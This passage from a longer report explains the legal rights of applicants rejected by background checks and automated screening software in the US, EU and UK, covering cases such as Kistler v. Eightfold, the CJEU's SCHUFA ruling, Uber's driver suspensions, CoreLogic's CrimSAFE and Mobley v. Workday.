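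After refusing an applicant, the employer must send another notice that names the screening company and states that the company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The act doesn't require the employer to explain the decision either. If a credit score contributed, the notice must include the score and the main factors that lowered it, but it needn't explain why the score was too low for the job.

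Landlords have to send only the notice after refusal, so a tenant may first see a mistake once someone else has the apartment.

The applicant can dispute any item with the screening company, which usually has 30 days to investigate and can take up to 45 if the applicant sends more information. It must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or can't verify. The employer doesn't have to keep the job open in the meantime.

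These rights work best against factual errors, such as a record that belongs to a namesake, but don't help much when the report is accurate. Suppose a 34-year-old applicant has a conviction for stealing from a store at 19. If she disputes it, the company will confirm that it is hers and leave it in the report. She can write to the employer about the fifteen years since, but this act doesn't require anyone there to read her letter. A clearance adjudicator would have to consider her age at the time and whether she had changed.

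The act generally bars screening companies from reporting arrests, debts in collection and most other unfavorable items that are more than seven years old. This limit doesn't cover convictions or jobs that pay $75,000 or more.

Even when a law requires employers to consider each applicant's circumstances, a court may not be able to review the employer's conclusion. Legal 500's *California Courts Cannot Second-Guess The Outcome Of An Employer's Individualized Assessment* (2026) describes a man who applied to be an office assistant at UCLA in 2021 and was rejected because of drug convictions from 2005 and 2007. A California appeals court held that judges and juries could review UCLA's procedure but not its assessment of the convictions.

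### Rejection by a ranking algorithm

An employer that rejects applicants with a ranking algorithm often sends none of these notices. According to Mondaq, algorithmic screens typically end most candidacies "without a letter, a copy, or a route to correct the underlying data". An applicant who suspects the software made a mistake may not know which company supplied it. Mary Louis did learn that she was refused because of her SafeRent score, but she couldn't appeal it.

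A lawsuit in California could change this. Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied online for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links that contained "eightfold.ai/careers". She got no interview, and nobody sent her a report to check. In January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued the software's maker, Eightfold AI, but not PayPal.

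The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* uses Eightfold's own publications to describe how the company computes a "Match Score". A language model compares the applicant's profile with the job description. The software then calculates features such as how much the applicant's skills overlap with those required, how their job titles have progressed, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and high performers in the same job. It combines these features into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Employers get a ranked list and, according to the plaintiffs, usually look only at the top of it.

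Eightfold says the score measures how well a person fits a particular job. But the plaintiffs point out that Eightfold's privacy policy allows it to draw inferences about applicants' behavior, attitudes and intelligence, which seem closer to character. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert".

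### Is a match score a consumer report?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies only if the score is a "consumer report" and comes from a "consumer reporting agency". Consumer reports include certain reports on a person's character or personal characteristics. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply consumer reports to others.

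The plaintiffs argue that this describes Eightfold because it gathers information from applicants, employers and sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, evaluates it, and sells the result to companies that are hiring. They add that Congress was already worried in 1970 that computers could make people unemployable through errors those people couldn't see. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported a similar reading in guidance covering companies that collect people's data to train algorithms for scoring workers. The bureau has since rescinded the guidance, but Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) notes that the underlying law hasn't changed.

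Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the tool uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide, and that the company does "not scrape social media and the like". In July, the company told the court that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

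Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, takes the company's side in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He argues that responsibility should depend on control, so a court should ask who gathered the data, who delivered the result and who decided when the software ran. These are good questions. He also argues that consumer reporting laws don't cover tools that produce an output only when a user prompts them. That argument is much weaker, because an ordinary screening company also searches its database only when an employer orders a report.

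Eightfold can draw on a stronger precedent. Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sued the mortgage company Fannie Mae because its software had reported a foreclosure to lenders, when the couple had actually sold their house for less than they owed. In *Zabriskie v. Fed. Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n* (Wallace, 2019), a federal appeals court ruled that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. The majority held that the lenders who used the software, not Fannie Mae, assembled and evaluated the information, and that Fannie Mae's purpose was to buy suitable mortgages, not to supply reports to lenders. Allen Matkins' *Ninth Circuit's Definition Of "Consumer Reporting Agency" Will Help Lenders Stay Compliant* (2019) notes that the panel was divided.

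This precedent binds the federal court hearing the Eightfold case. The majority's first reason would protect Eightfold if employers supply the data and run the software themselves. The second reason fits Eightfold less well, because employers pay it to help them evaluate applicants, whereas Fannie Mae was deciding which loans it would buy.

Eightfold could also argue that the act exempts information about a company's own dealings with the person it is reporting on. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that the court may consider this exemption. A judge in the same district relied partly on the exemption when dismissing a suit against LinkedIn in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015), because members had given LinkedIn the information in order to share it. The exemption would be harder to apply if Eightfold added material from other websites or employers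 to an applicant's profile.

A lot therefore depends on where the data comes from. If Eightfold looked Kistler up online and used what it found, it did something close to what a background screening company does. If the software read only the résumé she sent to PayPal, it more closely resembles a program that the employer runs on its own files, even though Eightfold trained it on data about millions of other people. Most of the complaint's claims about what Eightfold collected on Kistler are made "upon information and belief", which means that she infers them from the company's general practices, since she can hardly establish them directly without seeing her file.

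In April 2026, after the case moved to federal court, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. The judge cancelled an August hearing, choosing to decide from the written arguments, and had not ruled by early October. If the judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what the software did.

If a court makes a final ruling that match scores are consumer reports, the ruling would apply to past rejections as well as future ones. Mondaq warns that employers would have their own duties even if the vendor had promised to cover their losses. Someone in Kistler's position should then get a copy of the report before the employer rejects her, and could discover, for instance, that her profile left out her last job.

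She still might not learn why she scored 2.5. The act lets a consumer reporting agency withhold "risk scores" and other "predictors" when a person asks for their file, so she might have to rely on the copy from the employer. A right to correct her job history also wouldn't let her argue that the software should give job titles less weight. Mondaq also points out that an employer can't disclose a score that the vendor won't release or that somebody has already deleted.

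### How the procedures compare

The table is based on the procedure for defense contractors' employees and on the assumption that no court has classed ranking scores as consumer reports. It leaves out the extra rights that some states and the European Union provide.

| | Clearance denial | Employer's refusal over a background report | Rejection by a ranking algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Statement of reasons before the final decision | Before and after refusal | Often only a rejection |
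| Reasons | Specific allegations | The report played a part | Usually none |
| Evidence | Government's exhibits and witnesses, with exceptions for secrecy | Copy of the report | Usually none |
| Reply | Written answer and hearing | Dispute with the screening company | No general right |
| Independent decision-maker | DOHA judge, within the Defense Department | None; the screening company checks its own report | None |
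| Time limit | 20 days to answer, 15 to file an appeal | No fixed wait before refusal; usually 30 days to resolve a dispute | None |

A clearance applicant may have to wait months for a hearing and pay a lawyer, and the government has to provide a judge and an opposing lawyer. An employer that gets 5,000 applications for one job could not offer everyone such a hearing. But it could send each rejected applicant the data its software used and have a person review any correction, which would cost far less.

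### How often challenges succeed

For a 2012 Federal Trade Commission report to Congress, researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their credit reports from the three big bureaus. About a quarter found and disputed an error that might affect their credit score, and roughly four in five of them got at least one report changed.

About 21 percent of all participants in the commission's study of credit reports got an error corrected. Someone who looked only at the disputes might conclude that 80 percent of reports were wrong. The commission could calculate both figures because it had also recruited people with no complaint. Neither figure is an error rate for criminal record checks or for refusals, because the study covered credit reports.

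A company's decision to leave a disputed record unchanged doesn't prove that the record was right, either. When the commission followed up with people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, nearly 70 percent still believed that at least one of the disputed items was inaccurate, though some of them were presumably mistaken.

Appeals against refusals are harder to interpret because most of the people who don't appeal never have their cases checked again. Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 applicants, and 100 appeal at each:

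| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 50 | 400 |
| Wrongly refused applicants who appeal | 40 | 40 |
| Rightly refused applicants who appeal | 60 | 60 |
| Successful appeals by the wrongly refused | 30 | 30 |
| Successful appeals by the rightly refused | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |

Two agencies could both report that 40 percent of appeals succeed, even if 5 percent of Agency A's refusals are wrong and 40 percent of Agency B's are. At Agency B, nine in ten of the wrongly refused never appeal. They may have found another job, been unable to afford a lawyer, or never learned what the agency held against them. A ranking algorithm that gives applicants no reasons could produce almost no appeals, and its vendor might then cite the lack of complaints as evidence that it works.

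DOHA publishes its decisions, so anyone can count how often applicants win. The count would leave out people who never answered their statement of reasons, and probably some whose employers withdrew their sponsorship. It would also depend on the standard the judges applied. The Appeal Board checks for errors in the judge's decision, so it can uphold a refusal that its members would not have made themselves.

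Winning an appeal doesn't prove that the original refusal was a mistake. Some recruits cleared by the Metropolitan Police panel later committed misconduct.

To estimate its error rate, an agency would have to reinvestigate a random sample of everyone it refused, including those who accepted the result. Investigators would need to contact the applicants as well as reread their files. This would show how many refusals a better-informed adjudicator would reverse, but not how the applicants would have behaved in the job.

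## Legal rights to a human decision

In the United States, a refused applicant can sometimes dispute the evidence or the result, but private employers and landlords can generally leave the decision to software. European law restricts this even when the software is right, mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018.

### Article 22, element by element

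The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, divides the rule into three conditions. Article 22 applies only if all three hold:

1. There is a decision about a person. The court reads "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's reliability or behavior.
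3. The decision has legal effects, such as ending a contract, or affects the person "similarly significantly". The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention.

Refusing someone a job or a home will usually meet the first and third conditions, so most disputes are about the second.

The GDPR allows a decision of this kind in three cases. The first is when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. EU regulators accept in their guidelines, for example, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. The second is when EU or national law authorizes the decision and also protects the person's rights. The third is when the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for screening because the GDPR requires people to give it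 freely, and someone who urgently needs an apartment can hardly say no.

An organization that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must guarantee at least the same. The GDPR also restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on race, health, religion and political opinions. Software that rejected applicants over political views in their posts would need the applicants' explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

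The CJEU treats the "right" in Article 22 as a ban that organizations must obey even if nobody invokes it. Human review is a safeguard under the contract and consent exceptions, but it might not happen unless the applicant asks for it. Under the regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the GDPR doesn't specify how the reviewer should weigh the applicant's answer, so a landlord's employee could read sixteen years of rent receipts and still reject the applicant.

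### When a score is itself the decision

SafeRent argued in the Mary Louis case that landlords made the housing decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made much the same argument about lenders.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to court.

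In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court's findings, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The score therefore had a significant effect on the applicant, even if a bank employee signed the refusal.

The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain it, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ could then be left with no explanation from either company. Treating the score itself as a decision makes SCHUFA, which has the information, responsible for providing it.

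Under the ruling, SCHUFA can go on producing credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring met the requirements for an exception. That court had serious doubts, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The ruling also depends heavily on how businesses use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of the banks' behavior. There is no set percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Officers at the UK visa center in Croydon refused about half of the applications that the Home Office's tool rated red, far from "almost all". A rating used like that might not count as a decision, even though it strongly influenced who got a visa.

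A high refusal rate doesn't prove that people are following the score blindly, either. If a score is very accurate, a careful loan officer who never saw it would refuse most of the same people. Comparing these decisions with ones made without the score would help settle the question, as it would for Kupor's federal hiring officials.

### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

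In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law by not giving CK a proper explanation. The Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling because they decided that the company had already told her enough. She sued again, and the court appointed an expert. He wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

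The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) took a different approach, holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough by itself. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

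In the earlier tenant score example, Ana scored 450, the landlord required 500, and she had three debts in collection and five years of credit history. The company could tell her that she would have reached 500 with one debt in collection instead of three, or with fifteen years of credit history instead of five. It would also have to make clear which of her data it had used. She could then see that her rent payments were missing and point this out when she contested the refusal. The formula alone contains the same information, but few applicants would work it out.

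An explanation like this can show her how to get a different score, but not that the score predicts anything. She also can't easily check whether the company is describing the formula it really used, which CK doubted. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped with that, but it would also have exposed information about them.

If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant can see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk.

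### What counts as human involvement

Uber's treatment of drivers it suspected of fraud led to one of the clearest rulings on human review. The drivers were losing existing work, but Article 22 applies to applicants in the same way.

Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. The company said two members of its risk team then examined each case and had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. Four drivers who lost their accounts sued in the Netherlands, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved.

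The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced those decisions. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Lawyers at Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, quote the judges' conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

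The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber therefore had to show that the two employees had done something that could change the result, not just that they had agreed. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a first warning and then made its decision based on the conversation. An organization that records how often its reviewers speak to applicants, and what happens next, would be in a better position.

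The interview is still only modest evidence of a good decision. An interviewer might ignore what the driver says, and a reviewer might find an error in the trip records without ever calling the driver. The court could judge only what Uber proved about its process. The participants in the University of Washington hiring experiment would probably pass a test like this, even though they reproduced the software's bias.

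Uber also had to give the three successful drivers information about the automated decisions, and the court rejected its claim that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, almost €825 million, over other account closures. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, says there was no human intervention in these decisions. Some were temporary suspensions, but drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while they lasted. By the same reasoning, software that puts someone's job offer on hold could be making a significant decision even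 if a person later lifts the hold.

Uber will appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent closures, and that it closed only 126 European drivers' accounts over low ratings in 2021. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022 and began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Although the ban may apply without anyone invoking it, these drivers waited six years for a decision.

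### The UK's new rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", which is close to what the Amsterdam appeal court required. The larger change is that most automated decisions no longer need one of the three exceptions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this change as a move from a general ban to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rule took effect on February 5, 2026, and doesn't cover earlier decisions.

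An organization must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they want it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The government can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases, so it could decide whether a certain kind of quick sign-off is enough.

The change may make little difference to an employer with a huge number of applicants, which could already argue under the old rule that automation was necessary. Human review was available on request under that rule too, and under both rules it leaves mistakes uncorrected when the people affected don't ask for it. Suppose software rejects 4,500 people, 450 of them wrongly, and one in fifty of those rejected asks for a review. If the wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than the others, only 9 of the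 450 get a review, so even a perfect reviewer would leave 441 mistakes uncorrected. The change matters more to a small employer or landlord who could never have shown that automation was necessary.

Many employers don't realize that either version applies to them. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report on automated hiring, found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* notes that the problem was worst in shortlisting. If a recruiter reads only the shortlisted applications, the software alone has rejected the other applicants.

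Under the ICO's test, as summarized in Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a decision counts as human if a person can genuinely influence the outcome before it takes effect and has the authority and competence to change it. Reviewing a decision after the rejection email has gone out therefore doesn't make the original decision human, though it may satisfy the separate duty to provide human intervention.

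The report is based on conversations with more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). They are not a representative sample, and employers with something to hide were presumably less likely to volunteer. The report also gives the ICO's view of the law, which a court might not share. The ICO began consulting on new guidance on March 31, 2026, and DLA Piper's lawyers read the report as a strong signal that the ICO may take action against employers who don't comply.

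### The EU's postponed AI duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that make and use AI. Its high-risk category includes software for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates or assessing people's creditworthiness, and some tools for examining visa and asylum applications. Users of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must build the systems so that those people can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias and override the output.

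These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2, 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU can still rely on Article 22. The delay mainly affects applicants whom Article 22 doesn't cover because a person had some real influence on the outcome. For example, the act will not yet require an employer to train a recruiter who reads every application alongside an AI score.

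The act also gives people a right to ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a harmful decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies even when software didn't decide alone, which makes it broader than the one CK used. But it covers only listed high-risk systems, so the postponement probably affects it too.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it to clarify when automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would remove an applicant's best argument against the contract exception, since a person can nearly always read an application if the employer will pay for it. The safeguards would remain. The change needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and it was not part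 of the July amendment to the AI Act.

### Colorado and California

No US federal law gives job or rental applicants a general right to a human decision, but some states have started to create one.

As passed in 2024, Colorado's broad AI law covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who received an adverse decision would be told the main reasons, could correct wrong data, and could appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, and planned to revisit its contents before then, so the current text may differ.

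California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about employment, housing, lending and some other matters. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition is more precise than the UK's wording and would exclude a clerk who only forwards a score.

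Under the California rules, a business must tell people about the technology before using it on them and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if they can appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the decision. An employer also doesn't have to offer one if it uses the tool only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Whether an honesty score would qualify is debatable. An employer would probably argue that a cashier has to be honest, but it would need evidence that the score measures honesty.

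California's September 2026 law on dismissals made by AI alone protects employees, so it does little for job applicants.

### Who has to ask, and who is left out

These rights differ most in whether the organization must act by itself or the applicant has to ask for something.

| Rule | Who has to act | What a reviewer can change | Screening that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organization must obey the ban; the applicant asks for review under an exception | The decision | Decisions with real human involvement; national security vetting |
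| UK rule since February 2026 | The organization gives notice; the applicant asks for review | The decision | Same as Article 22 |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The developer and user of the system | The AI's output, but with no promise to review each case | Narrow tasks without profiling, such as some record matching; landlords' checks that don't assess credit; national security vetting |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed | The organization gives reasons; the applicant appeals | The decision, where review is feasible | Tools that are not a substantial factor |
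| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | The applicant opts out or appeals | The decision, on appeal | Some hiring tools; most background reports covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act; government agencies |

Security clearances fall outside nearly all of these rules. In the United States, clearance applicants are protected by the hearing procedure and by the design of the automatic clearance software, which can't refuse anyone. If an agency changed the software so that it could refuse people, applicants would still have the hearing but could not use the California rules to demand that a person decide first.

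The rights also belong only to the person the software judged. If the software wrongly clears a violent babysitter or a dishonest police recruit, the applicant has no reason to ask for human review. The families and members of the public at risk have no right to ask for it, and they probably don't know that software made the decision.

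## Who answers for a wrong decision

A vetting officer makes judgment calls about one applicant at a time, such as whether an old arrest still matters or whether an unpaid bill suggests dishonesty. When software does the screening, other people make these calls in advance, for everyone, without knowing who will apply.

### Where the officer's discretion goes

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how software took over routine decisions on student finance and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials had once had a good deal of freedom in deciding these cases. Computers first guided them through each case on a screen. Later the software handled routine cases by itself, and the people who turned the law into code became the most influential staff. Bovens and Zouridis thought this made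 the application of the law far more consistent, but they worried that designers were making legal choices without proper supervision. They wanted agencies to publish the decision trees and checklists in their systems.

In character screening, a vendor's staff choose which records to collect and how to classify them. Someone at the vendor or the user writes the rules, and someone sets the threshold. The buyer decides how many of these choices to leave to the vendor. When the Pentagon's researchers allowed automatic clearance even if an inquiry to a former employer could not be delivered, they decided for every future applicant a question that adjudicators would have decided file by file.

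A mistake built into screening software can harm many more people than the same mistake made by one officer. Suppose 2 percent of rental applicants have a pending criminal charge. An officer who reads 500 files a year and wrongly treats every charge as proof of guilt will harm about 10 people. A company whose software makes the same mistake while screening 100,000 applicants will harm about 2,000.

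### CrimSAFE and the landlord's settings

CrimSAFE, the product that flagged Mikhail Arroyo, let landlords make these choices from a menu. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the process in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The vendor, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (now SafeRent), sorted criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions into crimes against property, persons and society, with subcategories. Landlords chose which types of offense counted, how serious they had to be, and whether charges counted as well as convictions. They also chose how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and 7 for charges. CrimSAFE then reported whether the applicant had a matching record.

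By default, every user at the landlord could read the record itself. WinnResidential, the national company that managed the Arroyos' building in Connecticut, changed this setting so that leasing staff saw only the result. It worried that staff who earned commissions might let their own interests affect decisions that executives wanted to control. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left the person talking to the applicant unable to explain or question the result.

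Mikhail suffered a brain injury in an accident in 2015. In April 2016 his mother Carmen, whom a court had appointed to act for him, asked to move to a larger apartment so that he could live with her. CoreLogic's screening tool, CrimSAFE, returned "Record(s) Found". The trial ruling, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), records that leasing staff didn't tell her why he had been refused, and referred her to CoreLogic. CoreLogic told her it needed a power of attorney, which Mikhail was mentally unable to grant. It later agreed to accept her court certificate, but rejected the copies she sent because the seal wasn't visible.

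In December WinnResidential told Arroyo the reason was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. According to the Second Circuit, the charge was still pending when CrimSAFE reported it, and Arroyo learned in April 2017 that it had been withdrawn, though some accounts say a court had dismissed it before the report. A leasing agent who opened the court file in 2016 would have found an open case. But the agent could also have considered whether Mikhail, who was too badly injured to sign a legal form, was likely to steal, and CrimSAFE had no setting for that. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in about fourteen months after refusing him, ten days after a state human rights commission held a hearing.

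| Choice | Who made it | What they could see about Mikhail |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to hold and how to classify them | CoreLogic | At most, one entry in a database |
| Which charges to count, and from how long ago | WinnResidential's management | Nothing, since he had not applied |
| Whether to hide the details from leasing staff | WinnResidential's management | Nothing, since he had not applied |
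| What to tell his mother | Leasing staff | That a record existed |

Arroyo settled with WinnResidential. In 2018 she and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic, arguing that refusing tenants over criminal records disproportionately excluded Hispanic and Black applicants. After a ten-day trial, Judge Vanessa Bryant ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act didn't cover CoreLogic, because the landlord decided who could rent. But Bryant awarded $1,000 and punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for the months in which CoreLogic had demanded a power of attorney that was impossible to provide.

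The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* supported the appeal, but Arroyo lost in February 2026. The Second Circuit agreed with Bryant that a company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act even if it isn't the landlord. But it said Bryant shouldn't have first decided whether the act covered CoreLogic, because the act doesn't exclude any type of defendant. The test is whether the company's conduct directly caused the refusal, and the judges held that CoreLogic's had not, because WinnResidential had chosen the criteria, hidden the details and made the decision. The judges also reversed the award, because Arroyo never sent a valid copy of her certificate, even after CoreLogic explained the problem.

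The judges gave some weight to a message in the report that told the landlord to verify that the records applied and to follow its own policies. The leasing agent couldn't verify the record because WinnResidential had hidden it. That supports the court's view of who caused the refusal, but it also means the warning protected the vendor without helping Mikhail.

WinnResidential blamed the software in its reply to Arroyo's discrimination complaint, saying it did not know the facts behind the criminal record findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The courts attributed the refusal to WinnResidential, which was not a defendant because it had settled, so nobody was held liable for it.

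### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is trying to hold a software vendor liable for its customers' decisions to reject him. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal employment discrimination laws also apply to an employer's "agent", someone to whom it has delegated part of the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be one, because Mobley plausibly alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She wrote that distinguishing software from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.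 But she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She also said a vendor would not be an agent merely because an employer used its spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over 40.

CrimSAFE resembles the spreadsheet because the landlord chose the criteria. SafeRent's tenant score, whose weights landlords couldn't change, is closer to what Mobley describes. The two courts therefore disagree less than they seem to. They also applied different laws, and the Second Circuit had evidence from a trial, while Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

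*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends Lin's approach against the objection that employers don't control Workday as they would an agent, because they can't see how its software weighs an application. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or cancel the contract.

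Where the software only recommends, Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the recommendations. This accounts for automation bias, but it makes a vendor's liability depend on the habits of recruiters the vendor doesn't supervise. Chang also treats rejection within minutes as a sign that the vendor's software made the decision, but the employer may have written the rule the software applied, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing license.

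Holding the vendor liable wouldn't excuse the employer. California's 2025 employment rules define an agent to include someone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. An employer there would have trouble using an excuse like WinnResidential's.

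In May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't cover disparate impact on job applicants, although HR Dive (2026) notes that two appeals courts elsewhere have accepted it. In June she let claims under California law proceed, along with a disability claim that the tools screened people out over medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery, but she dismissed some other claims. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

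On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to split up the age group and to reject the plaintiffs' proposed classes, which also cover race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin is due to hold a hearing in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether the company really acted as an agent.

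### What a named officer makes possible

When an officer wrongly refuses someone, a supervisor can ask why, retrain the officer or remove them from the job. The file should also contain the officer's reasons. Companies can do some of the same for software.

| With a named officer | Closest substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | A log of the data, settings and result, and a rerun with one fact changed | Why someone chose the rule |
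| Retraining | A corrected rule or model, tested on old cases | A remedy for people already refused |
| Discipline | Contract penalties, lawsuits or loss of certification | Consequences for the person who made the choice |
| A record of reasons | The log, with a signed explanation of each rule | Facts that no rule covers |

A useful log of Mikhail's case would have included the court record and its source, the software version, the settings, and the name of the person who chose them. It would also have shown what the leasing agent saw and whether anyone opened the full record. Arroyo could then have made her first call to someone able to answer it.

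The log wouldn't have included WinnResidential's reason for counting pending charges unless whoever chose that setting had written it down. Designers can record their reasons, and some do so more publicly than most vetting officers. The Pentagon's researchers, for example, published their proposed changes to the automatic clearance rules under their own names, with the supporting evidence.

Audits can find patterns that aren't visible in any single file. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. These audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they wouldn't test Mobley's claims about age and disability, or whether the people rejected could have done the job.

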